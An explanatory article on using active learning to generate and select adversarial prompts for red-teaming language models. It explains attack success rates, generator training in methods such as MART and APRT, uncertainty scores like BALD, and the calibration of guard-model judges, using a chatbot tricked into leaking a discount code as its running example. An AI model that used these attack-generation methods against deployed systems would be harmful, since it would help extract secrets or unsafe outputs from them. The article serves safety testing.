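# Active learning for generating adversarial prompts

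## What are red teaming and active learning?

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find out how it fails. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to the 1960s, when the United States military used it in Cold War simulations to anticipate Soviet threats. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Active learning is a branch of machine learning in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled next, so that it needs fewer labels. It is useful in red teaming when a language model writes the attacks, because the model can write far more than anyone can afford to send and grade, and active learning can help choose which ones to test.

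People use "red teaming" loosely. *STAR* (2024) treats it as an umbrella term for any method that probes a system adversarially. *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean*, from the Georgetown think tank CSET, objects to this loose usage because red teaming is only one phase of testing and regulators may mistake it for the whole. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that the practice has narrowed to finding flaws in single models and neglects the interactions between models, users and their surroundings. Automated attack generation fits this narrow practice, since it sends prompts to one model and grades the text that comes back.

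### The parts of an automated attack

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service bot whose instructions contain a discount code that only staff may hand out. The shop wants to know whether a customer could talk the bot into revealing the code. The bot is the target model, the model being tested for failures. A second language model, the attack generator, writes messages that a customer might send. A judge, which can be a person, a classifier or another language model, then reads each reply and decides whether it reveals the code. A simple program that searches each reply for the code would almost be enough, though it would miss a reply that gives away all but the last character. There is no comparably simple check for a failure such as offensiveness.

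The usual summary number is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that the judge counts as failures. If the generator sends prompts $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the target answers with $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and the judge $J$ returns 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, then

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(x_i, y_i).$$

Fourteen leaks in 200 messages is a leak rate of 7%. The rate depends as much on the messages as on the bot, because a generator that only produces questions about delivery times will find no leaks, even in a bot that leaks readily. It also depends on whether an attempt means one try or several, so the same system can accurately be given different rates. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports that attackers who get ten tries succeed about 50% of the time. If the tries were independent and equally likely to work, each would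 succeed a bit under 7% of the time, since $1 - 0.933^{10} \approx 0.5$.

Official assessments still rely on attack success rates. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites falling success rates for prompt injection (attacks that insert instructions into the material a model reads) as a sign that training methods improved in 2025. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on invalid comparisons of success rates.

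### From human attackers to a trained generator

People wrote attacks in rounds before language models wrote them. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, adapted their method from secure programming. They first trained a classifier on Wikipedia comments to flag offensive messages. Crowdworkers then tried to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. The team retrained the classifier on the messages that fooled it and repeated the process, for three rounds of 1,000 messages each. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the latest one. For comparison, other workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages without trying to fool a classifier.

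The table gives each retrained classifier's F1 score, which balances missed offences against false alarms and reaches 100 for a perfect classifier.

| Test messages from | Trained on attacks, round 1 | Rounds 1–2 | Rounds 1–3 | Trained on 1,000 ordinary messages | 3,000 ordinary messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack round 1 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 | 51.7 | 68.6 |
| Attack round 2 | 0.0 | 64.4 | 62.1 | 10.8 | 31.8 |
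| Attack round 3 | 32.1 | 0.0 | 59.9 | 12.3 | 13.7 |

The zeros arise because workers in round 2 could only submit messages that the round-1 classifier missed. The same classifier scored 83.0 on ordinary offensive messages. A test set picked to defeat a model does not measure how often the model fails in general.

The headline comparison, 59.9 against 13.7 in the bottom row, is also a little unfair, because the first classifier had trained on other messages from the same round. A fairer comparison takes the two classifiers that had each seen only 1,000 collected messages and tests them on round 3, which was new to both. The one that trained on attacks scored 32.1 and the other 12.3. So training on attacks helped more than training on the same number of ordinary messages, at least against further attacks. But it also lowered the score on the original Wikipedia test, from 83.3 to 78.0 after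 three rounds.

Human attackers are expensive, though, and may become more so as targets improve. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) released 38,961 attacks against models of several sizes. Among models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (training on people's ratings of answers), larger ones were harder to attack. The other kinds of model showed no such trend.

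Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used a language model to write adversarial prompts. Their target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher also generated the attacks, and the judge was a smaller version of Gopher that the team had trained to recognise offensive replies. The judge can be anything that grades a reply, even a short program that checks for a social security number.

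They began with no training of the generator at all. A one-line instruction produced half a million conversation-opening questions, and the target gave an offensive reply to 3.7% of them, which comes to 18,444 failures. The team then tried three ways of putting those results to use:

- They showed the generator five earlier questions as examples before it wrote each new one. A question's chance of serving as an example was proportional to $e^{r/T}$, where $r$ is the judge's probability that the reply was offensive and $T = 1/10$. A question with $r = 0.9$ was thus about 3,000 times as likely to appear as one with $r = 0.1$.
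- They fine-tuned the generator on the questions that had worked, for a single pass over the data so as to keep some variety.
- They trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward that rose with the judge's score and a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as.

Reinforcement learning had the highest success rate, over 40% at the weakest penalty, but 78% of the questions generated at that penalty contained the same word. The generator was repeating one successful approach. This narrowing of output to a few similar attacks is called diversity reduction. With a stronger penalty, the generator's questions were about as difficult and varied as a set written by paid human adversaries.

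Perez and colleagues' methods were not active learning, and they did not call them that. They chose what to learn from by favouring queries that had already succeeded, but they did not try to limit how many they tested. About 480,000 of the first half-million queries turned up no failure. That is acceptable for a laboratory that owns the target model and uses a classifier as the judge, but a team that pays for every query, or has a person read every reply, would want to choose its queries more carefully.

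### Choosing what to label

Active learning addresses that problem. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) starts from tasks where examples are plentiful but labels take a lot of work to obtain. For instance, marking up the individual sounds in a speech recording can take 400 times as long as the recording. The learner trains on a few labelled examples, picks the unlabelled examples it would learn most from, and sends these to an "oracle", usually a human annotator. Then it trains again with the new labels. A labelling budget, written as $k$ in later papers, limits how many labels it can get.

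A toy example in Settles's survey shows why choosing which points to label can help. Points lie on a line, and those below an unknown threshold belong to class 0 while those above it belong to class 1. A learner that labels random points needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ labels to reach error $\varepsilon$. A learner that chooses can query the middle point, discard the half whose labels are now known, and repeat, which takes on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ labels. For a thousand points, that is about ten labels. This method requires a single clean threshold and an oracle that gives consistent answers, and a chatbot that leaks its code on one try but not on the next violates the second condition.

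Gains are smaller in more realistic settings. In a simulated task with 400 points in two overlapping clusters, a classifier reached 70% accuracy with 30 randomly chosen points labeled and 90% with 30 points near its boundary labeled. When the task was to tell baseball posts from hockey posts, training on 30 actively chosen posts gave 81% accuracy, compared with 73% for 30 random posts. Settles also reports that active learning needed more labels than random choice in some experiments, and that journals may prefer to publish successes. Labeling the top-scoring examples as a batch tends to work worse than labeling a random batch, because the top scorers resemble each other.

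Active learning methods differ in where the candidate examples come from. In the most common arrangement, pool-based active learning, the learner ranks a large collection of unlabelled examples and picks from it. If examples arrive one at a time, the learner can decide whether each is worth a label. The learner can also make up its own examples, which Settles calls membership query synthesis. When Baum and Lang tried this with handwritten characters in 1992, the learner produced hybrid shapes that no human could read or label. Settles expected that the same approach in language might yield gibberish. It worked much better for a "robot scientist" that designed and ran its own yeast experiments in a laboratory, because the label came from whether the yeast grew and nobody had to make sense of the query. Its materials cost a hundredth of what randomly generated experiments would have cost.

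An attack generator is closest to the robot scientist, because it writes its queries from scratch and gets the answers by running experiments on the target. The gibberish problem has mostly gone away, because a pretrained language model writes fluent text by default. Gradient-based search, which adjusts characters directly, often produces nonsense, which is one reason Perez and colleagues avoided it. But if the generator writes a thousand messages and the shop can test only two hundred, someone has to rank them and choose. That second stage is ordinary pool-based selection, with a pool that the generator wrote.

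Active learning and red teaming are less alike in their goals. In Settles's account, the goal of active learning is an accurate classifier, so a "no" from the oracle can be as useful as a "yes". A tester who is collecting failures benefits from a "no" only if it improves the next guess. Much of the disagreement over what to select for comes from this difference.

### From selecting to generating

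Since language models became good at writing, active learning in general has also moved from selecting examples towards generating them. *From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) surveys this change. Its loop has five steps (initialise, query, annotate, train, terminate) and is much like Settles's, except that a language model can carry out several of the steps. It can write the first labelled examples, so that the learner does not start from nothing. At the query step, it can pick an example from the pool $\mathcal{U}$ or write a new one, $x' \notin \mathcal{U}$. One system in the survey uses disagreement among a committee of models to guide the new prompts it writes, then sends them to human annotators. Others have the model write both examples and labels, and discard any that miss a set accuracy threshold.

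This makes the supply of candidates practically endless. Measuring the budget in labels made sense when each one took a person about the same effort, but the cost of a model's label depends on how much text goes in and out, so Xia and colleagues suggest measuring it in money. They also warn about using models to label text written by models. The labeling model may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the text, which would make results look better than they are. The tasks they list range from sentiment analysis to translation and do not include red teaming, but an attack loop that uses language models both to write prompts and to label the results has the same arrangement.

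### One round of the loop

Back at the shop, a full round might go as follows, with invented numbers.

1. Generate. The attack generator writes 1,000 customer messages.
2. Filter. A program removes near-duplicates and messages that have nothing to do with discounts. That leaves 600.
3. Select. The shop can afford 200 queries, so a selection rule scores the 600 messages and keeps 200.
4. Query the target. The bot answers all 200.
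5. Judge. A text search finds the full code in nine replies. A member of staff has time to read 40 of the others and finds five partial leaks. The remaining 151 go down as safe, unread.
6. Retrain. The shop updates the generator on some or all of the results, and the next round begins.

A filter drops messages that would be useless at any budget, while a selection rule chooses among usable messages because there isn't enough money to use them all. In this round, selection happens before the query, but it could also happen at two other points.

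Selection before the query saves calls to the target, but choosing well is hardest at this point because there is no reply yet and the choice must rely on a prediction. One way to make that prediction is to train a surrogate model, which takes little compute to run and guesses from the message alone whether the message will work. Selection before labelling saves the judge's time and can use the reply as well as the message. The shop also did this when it decided which 40 replies a person would read. Selection before retraining determines what the generator will imitate. It saves neither queries nor labels, since the shop has already made the queries and labelled the replies. Perez and colleagues selected only at this point.

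This choice has consequences that Settles's pool-based learner seldom faces. His pool usually stays fixed, so a poor choice wastes a label but leaves the other examples available for the next round. An attack generator that trains on this round's successful messages writes the next round's candidates, and any kind of message it stops writing can't be selected later. Selection also affects the measured success rate. The shop's fourteen leaks are 7% of the 200 messages it sent, but the rate among all 600 candidates might be higher or lower.

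Later methods repeat this round many times. *Automated Progressive Red Teaming* (Jiang, Jing and colleagues, 2024) retrains its generator after every round, as the earlier method MART did. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) periodically retrains the target as well. Both papers cite Settles and use the language of active learning, but neither method picks attacks by how uncertain their outcome is. Jiang and colleagues select attacks using scores for unsafe and helpful replies. Yun and colleagues train the target to refuse old attacks, which pushes the generator towards new ones.

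## What is the loop uncertain about?

Suppose the shop's bot answers a message with "I can't give you the code, but it's a season followed by this year's date." Two members of staff could disagree about whether that is a leak. Here the judge is uncertain how to label a reply that already exists. A surrogate model is instead uncertain about the outcome of a message that the shop hasn't sent, and might put the chance of a leak at 40%. The bot also picks its words partly by chance, so the same message sent ten times may produce four leaks and six refusals.

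People call all of these "uncertainty", but they require different actions. A second opinion can settle a doubtful label. Sending the message, and others like it, improves the surrogate's prediction. Testing can't remove the bot's randomness. Repeating the message gives a more precise estimate of the leak probability, but it doesn't make the next reply easier to predict.

Judge uncertainty is useful for deciding which replies a person should read. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a language-model judge that gives a verdict only when its uncertainty score is below a threshold. Above the threshold, it searches the web for evidence, and if it is still uncertain, it passes the case to a person. The threshold is set using cases with known answers, so that the error rate among the judge's verdicts stays below a chosen limit with high confidence. However, this judge grades answers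 to questions rather than replies to adversarial prompts. The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble those used to set the threshold, which would not hold for an attack generator that changes every round.

The shop can use the surrogate's uncertainty to choose which messages to send. The target's randomness shows how much to trust the result of a single try and how much an attacker gains by trying again.

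One probability can mix several kinds of uncertainty. A surrogate may return 0.5 because its training data contains nothing like the message, or because the data contains many similar messages and half of them worked. The most common uncertainty scores give both cases the same value.

### Scores from a single probability

A language-model judge writes words, so someone has to extract a probability from it. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, take the model's raw scores $z$ for its two label words, ignore every other word, and normalise:

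$$p = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}.$$

In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) instruct the judge to write a number between 0 and 1. A surrogate is usually an ordinary classifier and returns a probability directly.

Write $p_c$ for the probability of class $c$, and $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ for the largest and second-largest of these. Xia and colleagues list three standard scores for choosing what to label:

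- Least confidence is $1 - p_{(1)}$, and the rule picks the highest value.
- Margin is $p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$, and the rule picks the lowest value.
- Entropy is $H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$, measured in bits, and the rule picks the highest value.

Attack loops add outcome variance, which is the variance of the yes/no result when someone repeats the same attack. It equals $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the attack succeeds.

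With two classes, all four rank candidates identically. Let $d = |p - \tfrac12|$ be the distance from an even chance, so that the two probabilities are $\tfrac12 + d$ and $\tfrac12 - d$. Then least confidence is $\tfrac12 - d$, margin is $2d$, and outcome variance is $\tfrac14 - d^2$. The derivative of entropy with respect to $d$ is

$$\frac{dH}{dd} = \log_2 \frac{\tfrac12 - d}{\tfrac12 + d},$$

which is negative for every $d$ above zero. So each score depends only on $d$, and each treats a candidate as less uncertain the further $p$ is from 0.5.

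| $p$ | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy (bits) | Outcome variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

If a method only takes the top 200 of 600 messages and the label is leak or no leak, it makes no difference which uncertainty score it uses. The choice matters when a method adds the score to something else, such as a measure of variety, because the scores fall at different rates as the predicted probability moves away from 0.5. When the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9, least confidence falls by four-fifths and entropy by about half.

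The choice of uncertainty measure matters when there are more than two classes. In *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025), judges sort replies into refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. Suppose a judge gives these labels probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 for one reply, and 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 for another. Margin sampling picks the first reply because its top two labels are nearly tied. Least-confidence and entropy sampling pick the second because all three labels are still plausible.

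Entropy selection also has to score every candidate, which is slow with a large model and a large pool. *Active Sentence Learning by Adversarial Uncertainty Sampling in Discrete Space* (Ru, Feng and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that made each selection step 10 to 52 times faster on five datasets. It shifts the internal representation of a labelled sentence towards the classifier's decision boundary, then looks up real unlabelled sentences nearby. Despite the paper's title, the method doesn't look for failures in a deployed model. Scoring all 600 of the shop's messages with a small surrogate takes little compute anyway.

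### Separating lack of data from randomness

A loop needs more than one prediction per message to distinguish the two meanings of 0.5. It can get these by, for example, training several classifiers on the same labels from different random starts. The classifiers should agree on messages where the labels are enough to determine the prediction, and may differ on the rest.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, turn this into a score. Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters, $\mathcal{D}$ for the labels collected so far, $x$ for a candidate and $y$ for its unknown label. The most useful label is the one that most reduces uncertainty about $\theta$, so the natural score is the expected fall in the entropy of $\theta$:

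$$H[\theta \mid \mathcal{D}] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H[\theta \mid y, x, \mathcal{D}]\big].$$

Computing this directly means updating the model for every candidate and every possible label, which for 600 messages and two labels is 1,200 updates. But the quantity is the mutual information between $y$ and $\theta$, and mutual information is symmetric, so the same number comes from predictions alone:

$$I[y; \theta \mid x, \mathcal{D}] = H[y \mid x, \mathcal{D}] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[y \mid x, \theta]\big].$$

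The first term on the right-hand side is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and the second, which is subtracted from it, is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions. The score is high when the averaged prediction is uncertain but each model is confident, which *Galaxy Zoo* (2019) calls "confident disagreement between possible models". Houlsby and colleagues call the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD).

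Take five classifiers, all equally plausible so far, and two prompts:

| | Classifier 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Prompt B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The averaged prediction is 0.5 for both A and B, so both have an entropy of 1 bit, and they tie for first place on every score in the previous table. For A, each classifier's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the mutual information is $1 - 1 = 0$. For B, four classifiers predict 0.05 or 0.95, which gives each an entropy of 0.286 bits, and the fifth has an entropy of 1 bit. Their average is $(4 \times 0.286 + 1)/5 = 0.429$ bits, so the mutual information is $1 - 0.429 \approx 0.57$ bits.

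A label for B is more informative than a label for A because it changes the classifiers' weights, which all start at 0.2. Suppose the shop sends prompt A and it works. Every classifier gave that result the same probability, so Bayes' rule leaves the weights at 0.2, and the label reveals only the outcome of that one prompt. Now suppose the shop sends prompt B and it works. The new weights are proportional to the classifiers' predictions. The two classifiers that expected failure fall to 0.02 each, the two that expected success rise to 0.38 each, and the fifth stays at 0.20. The entropy of the weights falls from 2.32 bits to 1.75, a drop of 0.57, which matches the value calculated from the formula beforehand. A failure would have reduced the entropy by the same amount but favoured the two classifiers that expected it.

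One label can still mislead. If B really works half the time, a single success shifts weight to the classifiers that wrongly predicted 0.95. A second try that fails corrects this, giving a weight of 0.57 to the classifier that predicted 0.5 and 0.11 to each of the others.

Variance splits in the same way. For B, the total of 0.25 is the sum of the average outcome variance that the classifiers predict (0.088) and the variance between their predictions (0.162). For A, the whole 0.25 is predicted outcome variance. The variance between predictions measures model uncertainty, which more labels can reduce. A Gaussian process, another kind of surrogate, provides a variance of this kind without a committee.

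Houlsby and colleagues compared BALD with eight other rules, including random choice. On an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points on the boundary between the classes, selection by entropy alone did badly because it ignores how noisy the labels are. A committee that only counts votes also did badly, because it treats four members with predicted probabilities of 0.49, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51 as evenly split when they almost completely agree. But on many real datasets, entropy did as well as BALD, which they took as a sign that those datasets contain little noise. An attack loop is closer to the noisy case when its target answers at random, so running a committee is more likely to be worth the extra work there.

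Mutual information can be zero even when the classifiers are wrong. Five classifiers trained on the same labels can make the same mistake, so their agreement on 0.5 for prompt A might reflect a shared gap. A score of zero also doesn't make A uninteresting to a tester, because an attack that works half the time is a serious failure. The score only means that another label for A wouldn't improve the surrogate.

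### How often does the same attack work?

The direct way to find out whether a prompt is like A is to send it many times. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) did this in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* with 384 attacks that GPT-4o had written. They sent each attack 50 times, for a total of 19,200 runs, to a simulated application that also ran on GPT-4o. Each run had no chat history and a new random seed, and GPT-4o judged the replies. They call an attack's probability of success on one try its *discoverability*, and estimate it by the share of its 50 runs that succeeded. The estimates clustered near zero, but some were spread across much higher rates.

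An overall attack success rate doesn't show that spread. Suppose every message from one generator works 10% of the time, while a second generator writes nine useless messages for each one that always works. Both have a success rate of 10%. If an attacker sends each message ten times, about 65% of the first generator's messages will work at least once, compared with 10% of the second's. But only the second generator produces messages that work every time. Which generator is worse for the shop depends on whether a single leak is enough to do the damage.

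How many repeats does a stable estimate need? With $m$ independent repeats, the standard error of the estimated success rate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$, the square root of the outcome variance divided by the number of repeats. In percentage points:

| Repeats | True rate 50% | True rate 10% | True rate 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 | 9.5 | 4.4 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 384 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

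If an attack works half the time, its measured success rate over 50 repeats will usually fall between 36% and 64%. Freenor and colleagues chose 384 attacks because the standard sample-size formula gives that number for estimating the generator's overall success rate to within five points at 95% confidence. Estimating a single attack's rate that closely would also take 384 repeats, if its true rate is 50%. Repeating every attack 384 times would have taken 147,456 runs, and they settled on 50 repeats mainly to save computation. They also report that further repeats changed the estimates little, but they give no figures for this.

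Fifty tries per attack are enough to separate attacks that rarely work from attacks that usually do, and even ten would help a lot. They are less reliable for comparing two similar attacks. If both really work half the time, their measured rates will still differ by 20 points or more in about 6% of pairs. This matters because Freenor and colleagues used the rates to find pairs of similar attacks with very different success, and had a model use the differences to improve the generator's instructions. The improvement was larger than when they paired attacks by a single success or failure. However, one try per attack takes 384 runs and fifty tries take 19,200, so the comparison doesn't show that repeating attacks is the best use of a fixed number of runs.

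Repeating an attack 50 times may miss a rare failure. An attack with a true success rate of 2% has a 36% chance of never succeeding in 50 tries, and zero successes in 50 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

Not every prompt needs its outcome variance measured. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, at four settings of temperature (the parameter that controls how random a model's word choice is). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one kind of label across the 20 replies. The rest received the same label every time, so there was little outcome variance to measure. These were plain requests, and crafted attacks might well behave differently.

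Larsen measured how many replies it takes to identify a model's majority label, which is an easier question than the one Freenor and colleagues studied. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the majority label over all 20 replies for 92.5% of requests, three replies did so for 95.1%, and ten for 97.8%. But an attack that works 5% of the time and one that works 45% of the time have the same majority label. Ten replies are often enough to find out what a model usually does, but are much less informative about how often it does something else.

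Repeated runs also include noise from the judge. Even at temperature zero, where a model always takes its most likely next word, between 5% and 12% of requests received mixed labels over five runs, probably partly because calculations on graphics processors are not exactly reproducible. To isolate the judge's share, Larsen looked at requests where all five replies were identical. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, still gave mixed labels for 9 of 154 such requests to Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 1 of 643 to Llama. The judge in Freenor and colleagues' experiment also sampled at random, at temperature 1, so their discoverability figures combine the target's randomness with the judge's.

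### When the probabilities are wrong

Every score so far takes the probabilities at face value. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 80% of the cases it puts at 0.8 turn out as predicted. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ predictions by confidence into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

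$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\big|.$$

Judges in attack loops are often guard models, classifiers built on language models to screen prompts and replies. Liu and colleagues tested nine of them, and none had an average expected calibration error (ECE) below 11% on either prompts or replies. Several gave most of their predictions a confidence above 90%. Even models that classified accurately could be poorly calibrated. On jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get past a model's safety training), WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8 but an ECE of 34.9%.

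Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but later ones have the same weakness. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3Guard ranked unsafe text above safe text better than the other models they compared, yet had an average ECE of 13.8%. Their own model, which compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the text, had 8.8%. General-purpose judges can be worse. *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (2026) reports an ECE of 22% to 27% before correction, because the judge's confidence scores clustered at the extremes. Training may be part of the reason. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) argues that the reinforcement learning used for reasoning models would push even a perfectly calibrated decision towards overconfidence.

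*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) comes closest to the situation in an attack loop. In a check of 10% of the replies, a jailbreak classifier's average confidence on a model was only weakly correlated with how often its labels matched the check (0.31 across 12 models, not statistically significant), though twelve models are too few to rule out a moderate link. Agreement was lowest on the models that failed most often, so the labels may become less reliable as a successful loop raises the target's failure rate. However, the most vulnerable models were also the smallest and gave many incoherent replies, which may explain the low agreement.

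Poor calibration can mislead a rule that picks the most uncertain messages, even when the surrogate model ranks every message correctly. Suppose the surrogate's probabilities for the shop's messages are too high, so that a message with a true 0.5 chance of working gets 0.9. If the same shift applies on the log-odds scale throughout, a message that gets 0.5 has a true chance of only 0.1. The rule will then mostly pick messages that fail and skip those whose true chance is near 0.5. A rule that picks the likeliest successes would be unaffected, because it uses only the order.

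Overconfidence distorts mutual information differently, by exaggerating disagreement between predictions. If calibrated predictions for prompt B were 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7, its mutual information would be about 0.1 bits instead of 0.57. The loop would be requesting a label that could resolve far less disagreement than the score suggests.

A low ECE doesn't rule out either problem. If 95% of a model's predictions are very confident and well calibrated, and the other 5% are near the middle of the probability range and miscalibrated by 40 percentage points, the ECE is only 2%. Uncertainty selection would choose almost entirely from that 5%.

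Correcting the probabilities with labelled data helps, but the correction may not carry over to new material. Afrin and Shihab fitted corrections for 13 language-model judges on one task and applied them to another, 1,176 times. The judges rated whether answers were correct, not whether they were harmful. Platt scaling, a standard correction, made the probabilities worse in 34% of cases when fitted on the old task. Temperature scaling (which divides the log-odds by one fitted number) made them worse in 9% when fitted on 16 labels from the new task. They also prove that unlabelled examples from the new task can't guarantee calibration without further assumptions.

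An attack generator that retrains every round keeps changing the task, so the shop would need some fresh labels each round. These should come from a random sample of messages, because a sample picked for its uncertainty would be unrepresentative and borderline replies are easy to label wrongly. Temperature scaling would not fix the shifted surrogate. It leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged and preserves the order of two-class scores, so the loop would select the same messages as before. Platt scaling adds a shift, so it can change which messages score 0.5, but it has to fit two parameters from the same few labels.

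## Which attacks should retrain the generator?

Once the replies are in, the shop can work from results instead of predictions. Fourteen messages leaked some or all of the code, and 186 were recorded as safe. The shop now has to decide which of them the generator should learn from.

### Training on every success

The simplest rule is to train on every attack that worked. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) follows this rule. Its generator and target both started from the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, which the team had trained to follow instructions but had given little safety training. The team collected about 2,400 adversarial prompts and sorted them by topic and style. They first trained the generator on 1,700 of these to read one prompt and write another of the same topic and style.

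Each round then has five steps:

1. The generator reads the prompts that worked in the previous round and writes new ones like them.
2. The target answers the new prompts.
3. The judge, a reward model that stands in for people's safety ratings, scores each reply.
4. Every new prompt whose reply scores below a safety threshold joins the training set, paired with the older prompt it came from.
5. The generator trains on these pairs, with the older prompt as input and the new one as output.

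The generator does not train on prompts that failed. In the same round, the target trains on its own replies that scored well for both safety and helpfulness, so it becomes harder to attack each round.

Changing the generator's weights seems to help. Ge and colleagues tested a generator that had example attacks in its instructions but was never trained on them, and it had the lowest success rate of all the methods they tried. Gradient-based search did best at first but lost its advantage after the target's first round of safety training.

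The share of generated prompts that worked was 29.7%, 31.9%, 20.3% and 10.2% over four rounds. These figures can't show whether the generator got better, because the target was also getting safer. On 752 held-out adversarial prompts, the target's rate of unsafe replies fell from 31.4% to 4.8% according to the reward model, and from 17.2% to 8.0% according to human annotators. The reward model had also picked the training data, so its scores probably overstate the improvement.

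### Keeping only the rare successes

Training on every success favours easy prompts. Suppose the shop has four starting prompts and the generator makes ten attempts at each, with different wording every time. The outcome variance below is calculated from the observed success rate, which is affected by chance in both the generator's wording and the bot's reply.

| Successes in ten attempts | Outcome variance | Examples if the shop trains on every success | Examples under an APRT-style threshold of 3 |
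|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

If the generator trains on every success, its training set has examples from three of the four prompts, but ten of the sixteen examples come from the prompt that always succeeds. The generator would train mostly on a weakness it can already exploit every time.

Jiang and colleagues make a similar complaint about MART, that its indiscriminate choice of successes gives the generator no useful direction. Their own method, Automated Progressive Red Teaming (APRT), keeps an example only when few attempts in its group succeed. A model that stays fixed between rounds expands 8,881 harmful requests into new ones, a filter removes those too close to the originals, and the attack generator rewrites what is left. The selection rule then appears to work like this:

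1. The generator writes several versions of each request, and the target answers all of them.
2. Two reward models score each reply against the original request, one for safety and one for helpfulness. An attempt succeeds if the reply is unsafe enough and also helpful enough, so a harmful but useless reply doesn't count.
3. The rule gathers the successful attempts in each group.
4. If a group has fewer successes than a set threshold, the rule picks one of them at random and adds it to the new training set. Otherwise the group adds nothing.
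5. Selection stops once the new set passes a size limit.
6. The new examples join those from earlier rounds, and the generator continues training from its last checkpoint.

That is a charitable reading, because the published pseudocode is unclear about what a group is. Its outer loop runs over attempts and its inner loop over requests so, taken literally, the first group contains the first version of every request, the second group contains the second version, and so on. The count would then be the number of requests that succeeded in one pass. With thousands of requests, almost any pass would exceed a small threshold and add nothing, and a pass below the threshold would add a single example. Grouping by request fits much better with the paper's stated aim of prioritising challenging samples.

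The pseudocode would also try to draw an example from an empty set whenever a group had no successes, because zero is below any positive threshold. The rule needs a minimum of one success, which the table above assumes. The paper's text seems to describe a filter that removes requests the target fails to refuse, but the pseudocode keeps only requests that already draw an unsafe and helpful reply. The paper gives no values for the threshold or the number of attempts, so anyone reproducing the method would have to look for them in the released code.

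Jiang and colleagues call this active learning, but their rule selects for difficulty, not uncertainty. It uses no surrogate model or predicted probabilities, and it doesn't estimate how informative a label would be. In the table, selecting by outcome variance would pick the prompt with five successes, which the APRT-style rule discards. Prompts with one success in ten and nine in ten have the same outcome variance, but only the one with one success passes the threshold.

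A short calculation shows what such a rule looks for. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, ten attempts produce one or two successes with probability

$$10p(1-p)^9 + 45p^2(1-p)^8.$$

This is about 10% at $p = 0.01$, 58% at $p = 0.1$ and 5% at $p = 0.5$. It peaks at $p = 1/7$, whereas outcome variance peaks at $p = 1/2$. Raising the threshold moves the peak toward higher $p$. At a threshold of ten, the rule keeps every prompt with at least one success and one failure, and the peak is at $p = 1/2$. The threshold, which the paper doesn't state, therefore determines how much the "difficult" prompts differ from the "uncertain" ones.

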